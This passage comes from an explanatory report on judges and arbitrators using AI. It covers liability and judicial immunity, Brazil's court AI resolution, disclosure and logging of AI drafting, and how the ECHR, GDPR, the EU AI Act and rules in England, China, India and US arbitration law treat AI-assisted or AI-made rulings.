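Courts have hardly begun to consider claims against suppliers. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed a lawsuit by a lawyer whom court officials had referred for discipline over AI errors in a brief, and declined to take up the lawyer's product liability claims against OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). That leaves open what a supplier would owe someone who lost a case because of its software. Briggs points out that judges take an oath and answer to professional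 standards, while the AI platforms belong to a few large companies, most of them American, that owe the United Kingdom no loyalty.

### Can the loser sue a judge who left the ruling to AI?

In the United States the answer is no, at least according to *Phillips v. Parlade*, which a federal court in Nevada decided on 12 August 2026. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, had a family case before a state judge, Mari Parlade. She rejected five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said he had included the heading, but not in capital letters. He took the rejection as proof that AI had read the motions and that the judge had not checked the result, as Yona explains in *No Can Sue*.

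That is weak evidence, since a simple text search or a hurried clerk could make the same mistake. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, adds that no fact in the decision suggests Parlade used AI. The federal court never decided whether he did. It considered only whether Phillips could sue if his allegation were true.

US judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their rulings, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeal court, applied this rule to a claim about a judge's sentencing decisions. The immunity does not apply when the act was not judicial or when the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips relied on both exceptions, arguing that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates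 the whole decision has no jurisdiction to issue it.

Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, this ruling concerned Phillips's own case, and he had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers. He also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so he cannot bring the same claim again.

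A judge's immunity from damages depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not on how the judge reached the result, so a judge who tossed a coin would probably be immune. But immunity does not prevent discipline. In 2007 Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge who, among other misconduct, had tossed a coin to settle a dispute over visits to a child.

Phillips could still appeal the rulings or ask a higher court for a writ, an order that can correct a lower court. Immunity from damages also doesn't automatically protect judges from prosecution. In a 2025 case unrelated to AI, a federal magistrate judge declined to extend that immunity to criminal charges, as All Rise News reported in *Judges don't have Trump-like criminal immunity, court finds*.

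A decision can therefore be overturned because it was left to AI, without the decision-maker owing damages. The Quebec court annulled Jeanniot's award because it concluded that he had delegated his decision, but did not order him to pay anybody.

A reasonable objection to Navarro's result is that immunity exists so that judges can use their own judgment without fear of being sued, and a judge who leaves everything to a machine has used none. However, an exception for AI would let any disappointed party demand to know how the judge had reached the decision. Phillips's case shows the danger, since the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counts it as at least his tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of them.

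A compensation fund would avoid that problem. The driver would have to show that the ruling was wrong and caused a loss, but not what the judge was thinking. Court fees could pay for it, as with the fund suggested earlier for repeated errors.

### Brazil makes the judge responsible

Brazil has tried to settle in advance who is responsible when a judge uses AI. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sets rules for the country's courts, and Article 19 contains most of those on LLMs. Judges and their staff may use LLMs as support, preferably through access that the court provides and monitors. If the court offers no AI tool designed for judicial work, a judge may take out a private subscription.

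A judge who uses a private subscription to an AI tool must have training and must tell the court about the tool. The judge may not give it confidential documents unless they are anonymised or protected by effective safeguards. The judge also may not use it for "high-risk" tasks, which include weighing evidence in disputed cases and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. A Brazilian judge who had decided that the driver owed 600 euros could ask a private chatbot to help word that decision, but could not ask it how much the driver owed.

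Under Article 19 of the resolution, a judge who uses a private tool must check its output and remains "integralmente responsável", or fully responsible, for the decision and the information in it. Briggs told his Oxford audience that judges have no equivalent liability when they use approved court tools. Article 20 contradicts this, at least for LLMs that courts buy, because it repeats the same clause for them.

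It is less clear what "fully responsible" means in practice. The clause mainly stops judges from blaming the software, for example when they cite a precedent it invented. The resolution sets no penalty for a judge who signs a bad draft, and it creates no right to compensation for the person who lost because of it. A national committee monitors breaches. Under Article 40 this monitoring is not disciplinary, but the committee can refer a problem to a body with the power to act.

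The automatic record of AI drafting is for statistics, monitoring and possible audits, and judges don't have to mention the AI in their rulings. Courts must report harmful AI incidents to the national committee within 72 hours, but the resolution sets no matching deadline for telling the people affected. The court could therefore know that AI had helped write the judgment against the driver while the driver did not.

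### The moral crumple zone

Making the judge fully responsible is fair only if the judge could have prevented the mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they take protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

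One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made mistakes, but the headline left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

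Under draft and sign-off, a judge could end up in the same position. Suppose a court administration expects nine rulings a day from each judge, the Brazilian average that Briggs cites, and buys software whose drafts sometimes omit important messages. At the earlier estimate of 94 minutes per case, reviewing nine drafts carefully would take about 14 hours. The judge skims them, doesn't notice that one omits the message of 3 May, and is blamed instead of the people who set the target and bought the software.

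The two US judges who withdrew rulings in 2025 fit the idea less well. They were in charge of the usual checks, which would probably have caught the invented quotations. The person using AI in a judge's chambers may also be someone other than the judge. Both judges apologised, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), but in their letters they also pointed to the junior people who had typed the prompts.

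A judge also has more power than a control room operator. The operators had minutes to act on misleading readings, while a judge can open the file, refuse to sign, or take longer and let the queue grow. Immunity shields a US judge from damages, so the judge mostly faces criticism, with discipline in serious cases.

Planted errors could help show whether a judge was careless or had too little time to do the job. Suppose judges miss 20% of drafts with a missing message when they have 94 minutes, and 80% when they have 30. If a judge with 30 minutes misses one, most colleagues would have done the same, and the court should look first at whoever set the pace. But if a judge with 94 minutes misses four out of five such drafts, carelessness is a likelier explanation. A typical judge would miss at least four of the five less than 1% of the time, provided the drafts are equally difficult and the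 misses are independent.

### Why a named judge still helps

The opposite worry is that blaming "the system" leaves no one responsible. If the judge, the court manager and the supplier each contributed a little to the mistake, each can blame the other two. Meliniotis wants a person who formed the judgment and is willing to defend it. With a name on the ruling, the driver also knows whose reasons to challenge, and the judge has a strong motive to refuse a tool that keeps producing bad drafts.

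This argument is right about reasons and partly right about discipline. Naming a judge does little for compensation, since the named judge is usually immune from lawsuits. It also works badly if that judge has only ten minutes per case, because disciplining them would not give the next judge more time.

A court could name both the judge who answers for the ruling and an official who answers for the tool, including its testing, the time allowed for review and the response to known faults. Article 39 of Brazil's resolution partly does this by requiring courts to publish, for each AI system, the names of the people responsible for carrying out the project and accounting for it. If Michigan had named such an official for its fraud software, people would at least have known whom to ask why the questionnaires were going to accounts nobody read.

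### How one tax judge disclosed his use of AI

A judge can also explain in the ruling what the AI did. The best example so far is Judge Christopher McNall's decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), in the UK's First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber). Eleven taxpayers were disputing about £15 million with HMRC, the tax authority, and wanted it to hand over more documents. McNall ordered a further search for some of the documents and refused the request for others.

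At the end, the judge wrote that he had used AI for the first time in a decision. He had used it mainly to summarise the documents, treating the summaries as a first draft and satisfying himself that they were accurate. He had not used it for legal research. The tool was Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can use through their secure platform.

McNall also explained why the case was suitable. It was a procedural dispute, and both sides had made their whole arguments in writing and agreed that he could decide it without a hearing. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The car repair case would not meet that last condition if the garage and the driver disagreed about what had happened.

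He did not think judges generally have to describe their preparatory work. Under an earlier ruling he quoted, a fair reading of the decision must show the judge's own independent judgment. He wrote, "I am the decision-maker, and I am responsible for this material."

McNall's disclosure is a good model because he specified which stage the AI handled and which it didn't. But the parties still have to trust his account. They learned of the summaries after he had decided, and couldn't check whether one had left out a good point. The American Arbitration Association handles this better by showing both sides the AI's summaries before the decision.

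Without disclosure, even an appeal court may be unable to tell whether a judge used AI in the case it is reviewing. A federal trial judge told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI as an aid in a case about Texas election law. When an appeal court later reviewed one of his election cases, it said, "Whether it was this case is uncertain" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

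Briggs asks whether rules should require judges to disclose that they used AI for a draft. The rules should require this, at least when AI has summarised the evidence, proposed a result or written the reasons. Brazil's internal record is of little use to a losing party who doesn't know to ask about it. Disclosure will encourage some hopeless appeals, but a sentence or two like McNall's would take the judge almost no effort.

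### What a log would have to contain

A disclosure is the judge's own account, so an appeal court sometimes needs a way to check it. Suppose two judges sign identical rulings that the driver owes 600 euros. Their logs might look like this.

| Log entry | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the case file | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| Opens the garage's messages | 9:20 | Never |
| Records a provisional view | 10:00, "600 euros, wrong part fitted" | None |
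| Instruction to the AI | "Write up this decision" | "Decide this case and write the ruling" |
| Changes to the draft | Adds the message of 3 May to the reasons | Corrects one spelling mistake |
| Signs | 10:25 | 9:10 |

The two judges could not be told apart by their rulings alone. The order of events matters most, because a provisional view recorded after the draft arrived may just repeat the draft. A record that said only "generative AI was used" would be the same for both judges, and Article 19 of the Brazilian resolution requires little more than that. For high-risk systems, Article 13 also requires a record of how much human supervision contributed to the results.

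The log should also identify who gave each instruction, since an intern or clerk may have done so without the judge's knowledge. It should save the model version and documents, which a court needs to reopen faulty rulings, as well as the full text of every answer, including drafts the judge rejected. Rerunning the request later is no substitute, because an LLM may decide the same case differently the second time. For triage, the court needs the score, the threshold and any change of track. For a second opinion, it needs each flag, when the judge saw it and what the judge did next.

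Privacy rules can make it harder to tell who made a decision. Article 20 of the Brazilian resolution requires the AI systems that courts buy to protect privacy by design, including the option of not storing prompts or of deleting them. Suppliers shouldn't hold a family's court papers on their servers for years. But if nobody keeps the prompts, an appeal court can't tell whether the judge asked the system for better wording or for a decision. The court could keep its own encrypted copy and require the supplier to delete the rest.

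Courts should also keep faulty rulings on the public docket, clearly labeled "withdrawn", so that people can see what went wrong without being misled about the law. The two US judges removed and replaced theirs, though both said their clerks' offices still had the originals, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Judges can game even a complete log, just as they can game review times, and it won't record an intern using a chatbot on their own phone. The log is strongest as evidence when it contradicts the judge's account, for example by showing that the judge signed without ever opening the file.

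The log should stay sealed unless a party gives a specific reason for doubt, such as a citation that doesn't exist or a ruling that describes the wrong contract. An appeal judge could then inspect it and tell both sides only what is relevant to that doubt. Phillips's complaint about capital letters might have narrowly met that standard. If the Nevada court had kept such a log, an appeal judge could have checked in a few minutes whether its AI tools had processed his motions and whether Parlade had opened them herself.

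## Which arrangements does the law allow?

Many of the rules that now apply to AI in courts originally had other purposes, such as preventing unfair trials or stopping banks from refusing loans by computer. On the whole, they allow AI to triage cases, write drafts and give second opinions under certain conditions. They leave little room for AI rulings that become final if nobody appeals.

### May a machine be the tribunal?

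Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, anyone who faces a criminal charge or has a dispute about civil rights must get a fair, public hearing without unreasonable delay. The body that hears the case must be an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The text doesn't say that the tribunal must be human, because in 1950 there was no need to. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human"), notes that European courts have not yet had a case involving an AI judge.

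Farooqui argues that Article 6 already requires a human judge and that the law should state this explicitly. Software depends on the people who build and train it, so it lacks a judge's independence. A court must also genuinely consider each side's arguments, which Farooqui doubts a machine can do. Zou and Lefley, whom Farooqui cites, add that being heard by another person is part of being treated with dignity.

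LLMs can now write reasons in ordinary language, so another of Farooqui's objections, that an algorithm can't do this, is out of date. Those reasons may not show how the system reached its result, however. The objection about independence is stronger, because a government that controlled a court's AI could change the outcome of thousands of cases by editing one instruction, with no judge to refuse.

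The wording of a right to a human judge would determine which arrangements it forbids. Farooqui wants human judges to make or "superintend" final decisions, which would allow an AI to draft a decision for a judge to sign off. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe wants a human judge at every stage and would not let judges delegate even part of a decision. That would rule out having an AI decide cases at first instance, and probably also having it write any draft that proposes who should win.

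In October 2025, Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN expert on judicial independence, urged governments to keep judges in control of AI, according to Scoop's *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025). She has also said that a fair tribunal requires "access to a human judge", which a right of appeal might provide. But under guidelines from the Council of Europe, the output of generative AI is never binding, whereas an AI ruling that nobody appeals does bind the loser. Neither her statements nor the guidelines are themselves law.

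The best legal argument for letting AI decide cases at first instance is that a full appeal to a human judge can make up for a defective first stage. In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), a case about doctors' disciplinary bodies, the Strasbourg court accepted that a body may fall short of Article 6 if a proper court can review its decision in full. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), it let officials punish minor traffic offences on the same condition. A parliament could try to present an AI's ruling on a repair bill as a similar step before the real court case.

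*De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984) limits that argument. The court held that an appeal did not make up for bias in a first-instance criminal court, because ordinary courts have to meet Article 6 themselves. An AI that officially sits as a court is therefore harder to defend legally than one that works before a case reaches court. The human judge must also be able to reconsider both facts and law, which favours de novo review over the clear error test.

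But Article 6 also guarantees a ruling within a reasonable time, and the Strasbourg court has repeatedly ruled against countries whose civil courts were too slow. Leaving every decision to human judges is therefore not necessarily the legally safe choice for a court with a backlog of several years.

### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to have software alone make a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and whoever makes the decision, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

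An AI ruling that the driver owes 900 euros clearly has legal effects. Because the driver has no contract with the court, an AI could decide the case at first instance only with the driver's explicit consent or under a law with safeguards. Article 22 therefore restricts this arrangement but does not ban it. Deputat (2025), in *Civil Justice in the Age of AI*, points out that the Article 22 right does not extend to AI that assists a judge and belongs only to natural persons. If the garage is a company, it can't rely on Article 22.

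The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) made the line between assisting and deciding less clear. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether the applicant would repay. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained only its general method, citing trade secrecy, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

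The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank that refused the loan couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it hadn't refused the loan.

The same reasoning could apply to a triage label such as "no real defence" if the judge on the short track nearly always follows it, or to a draft ruling that a judge skims and signs. The analogy is imperfect because a court that runs its own AI can be asked for the explanation that the bank couldn't give. A second opinion that arrives after the judge has reached a view is the least likely of the four arrangements to fall under Article 22.

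The UK inherited Article 22 and then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can usually make such decisions if they tell the people affected, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

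If AI decides cases at first instance, this change makes the type of dispute matter. The car repair case contains no sensitive data, so data protection law would probably not prevent AI from deciding it. Compensation for injuries, which Vos gave as an example of routine work for machines, depends on medical records and would face the stricter limits. AI could not decide either case under data protection law alone, because that law gives no machine the power to issue a judgment. Vos wants Parliament to act first, and wants anyone who gives up a human decision to do so knowingly.

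The legal test for draft and sign-off is whether the judge's involvement is meaningful. The Act does not set a minimum review time, though ministers can make rules on what counts as meaningful. A judge who reads the file and checks the draft against it should pass easily, but one who only skims the draft may not. Showing that a court's judges catch most planted errors would be better evidence of meaningful involvement than their signatures.

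### What does the EU AI Act require of courts?

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) classifies AI as high-risk if its purpose is to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The Act allows high-risk systems but gives their suppliers and users extra duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that a system classified as high-risk may still be unlawful under other rules.

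The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples that fit three of the four arrangements well.

| Arrangement | Usually outside the high-risk rules | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Sorting claims by type, or assigning judges by workload | Advising whether a claim is admissible, even if staff review the advice |
| Draft and sign-off | Improving the style of a judgment the judge wrote | Drafting the result or the reasons, even for small claims and undisputed debts |
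| AI second opinion | Listing facts that a finished draft fails to address | Suggesting how the judge should resolve those facts |

The Commission looks at what a system does as a whole, not at each part. Software that only groups similar cases could be exempt, but not if it also finds past rulings and suggests text for the new ruling. That could matter for OLGA in Stuttgart, which now does more than sort diesel appeals.

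The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a drafting tool stays in the high-risk category even if a judge carefully reviews its output, because the review doesn't change the tool's purpose. These classifications could still change, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

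Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or reverse its output. Courts must give this job to people with the necessary training, authority and support. They must also tell the parties that they are using such a system, which judges in Brazil do not have to do. Someone harmed by a decision can ask what part the AI played in it.

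Article 14 is mostly about what the judge can do. A drafting tool with clear warnings and a working "reject" button could meet it even if the judge has nine cases to finish that day. The duty to provide support might justify demanding more time, but the Act sets no minimum.

It is less certain whether the Act bans AI from deciding cases at first instance. Recital 61, part of the Act's introduction, states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Deputat concludes that the Act in effect prohibits AI from being the sole decision-maker in court. That is a natural reading, since the high-risk category covers systems that *assist* a judge. But a recital only helps interpret a law and can't create a ban by itself, and the Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't include AI judges. Article 6 of the Convention is therefore a firmer basis for a challenge.

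Courts don't have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new date for court systems as 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, and only one had appeared by October. The Council of Europe points out that from December 2027 courts may also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Until then, the GDPR and Article 6 provide most of the protection.

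### Rules in England, China and India

The English judges' statement of October 2026 is policy, not law. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describes its approach as "cautious but positive", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides senior judges, the court service and the justice ministry when they plan training and pilots. It rules out replacing judges, but a litigant could not overturn a judgment just by showing that a pilot had departed from the policy.

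In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions that bar AI from deciding a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is only for reference, and the judge remains responsible and can choose not to use it. The opinions also encourage courts to use AI for drafting, finding similar cases and warning about unusual rulings.

India's rules are the most detailed of the three, but they are not yet in force. The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) in June and accepted comments until 15 July. The Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft in November.

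| | England and Wales (policy) | China (2022 opinions) | India (draft rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Allowed as support | Encouraged | Allowed with approval, but no risk scores |
| Draft and sign-off | Allowed if the judge still decides | Encouraged, for reference only | Needs specific approval and an independent evaluation by the judge |
| AI first instance | Ruled out | Barred | Barred, even with an appeal |
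| AI second opinion | Allowed as support | Encouraged, including warnings about unusual rulings | Advisory only, and no prediction of outcomes |

The Indian draft sets a presumption in favour of courts using AI responsibly, but some of its bans are very broad. It forbids AI systems that nobody can explain wherever they may materially affect a party's rights. An LLM can always produce an explanation, but it may not accurately describe how the LLM reached its answer, so a strict reading could bar LLMs from drafting rulings. The draft is surprisingly loose elsewhere, since an official can skip checking an AI's output by recording a reason.

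The draft also bans risk scores for any purpose, including bail, without exception. In the EU, an AI system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend would usually be high-risk, and the European Commission treats criminal courts as law enforcement authorities for this purpose. Wisconsin is more permissive. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) recounts that the state's Supreme Court allowed risk scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*, provided that judges receive written warnings about the scores' limits and use their own judgment.

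A complete ban prevents judges from using a score to avoid responsibility for their decisions, but it may also prevent better decisions, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study would have done better to follow the score. India would give up that possible improvement even in courts that could show their score was accurate.

### Can the parties agree to a machine?

An arbitrator's power comes mainly from the parties' agreement, so the parties can choose procedures that a state court could not impose on them. They can also give up some of their rights under Article 6, as long as they do so freely and clearly.

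Consent in a standard contract may not be free. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the Strasbourg court held that a speed skater had not freely chosen sports arbitration, because she had to accept it or stop competing professionally, and that she was owed the full protection of Article 6. A customer who can easily go to another garage has more choice than she did, but one who finds the same clause in every insurer's contract may not.

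The law limits which arrangements parties can choose, even when they consent freely. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person. The AI Act's high-risk category covers systems that assist judges and also those that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, so companies can't avoid its duties simply by going to arbitration.

In the United States the main question is whether a court will enforce an award that AI made alone. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, the winner can ask a court to confirm an award, which turns it into a judgment. The court can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. If the Act did not apply, the winner would have to sue for breach of the agreement to accept the AI's answer, and the loser could raise the usual contract defences.

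Evans argues that people may validly agree to let AI decide, just as they may agree to respect a coin toss, but that the result is not an "award" under the Act. Courts give words in a statute the meaning they had when Congress passed it, and in 1925 "arbitrator" meant a person. The grounds for overturning an award, such as corruption, also make little sense for software. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* that parties can't add to these grounds, and Evans reasons that they can't redefine "arbitrator" either.

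Imre Szalai, a law professor whom Evans quotes, makes the opposing argument. The Act's supporters were merchants who wanted quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and Szalai thinks its flexible idea of arbitration can include AI if the parties choose it. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), Amy Schmitz, another law professor, says that the Act basically enforces agreements according to their terms, but that an award no human has signed off on is questionable.

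Evans probably has the better prediction, because the current Supreme Court pays close attention to the original meaning of statutes. But the argument from *Hall Street* is weaker than it looks, because the Act lists the grounds for overturning an award but never defines "arbitrator". Everyone in 1925 pictured a person, but the word can still cover something new that does the same job.

The American Arbitration Association avoids most of this risk by having a human finalise and sign each award, but it is still unclear how much the human must do. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side claimed that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 without settling the question, because the sum in dispute was too small to give the court jurisdiction.

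David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. The Quebec court that annulled Jeanniot's award inferred from his false citations that he had delegated the decision. If American courts are less willing to draw that inference, an award that an arbitrator secretly let AI decide could be easier to enforce than one that both sides openly asked AI to decide.

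In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton warned that federal law might override a complete state ban on AI in arbitration. Even a valid ban would be hard to enforce, because arbitration is confidential and the losing side seldom sees how the arbitrator wrote the award.
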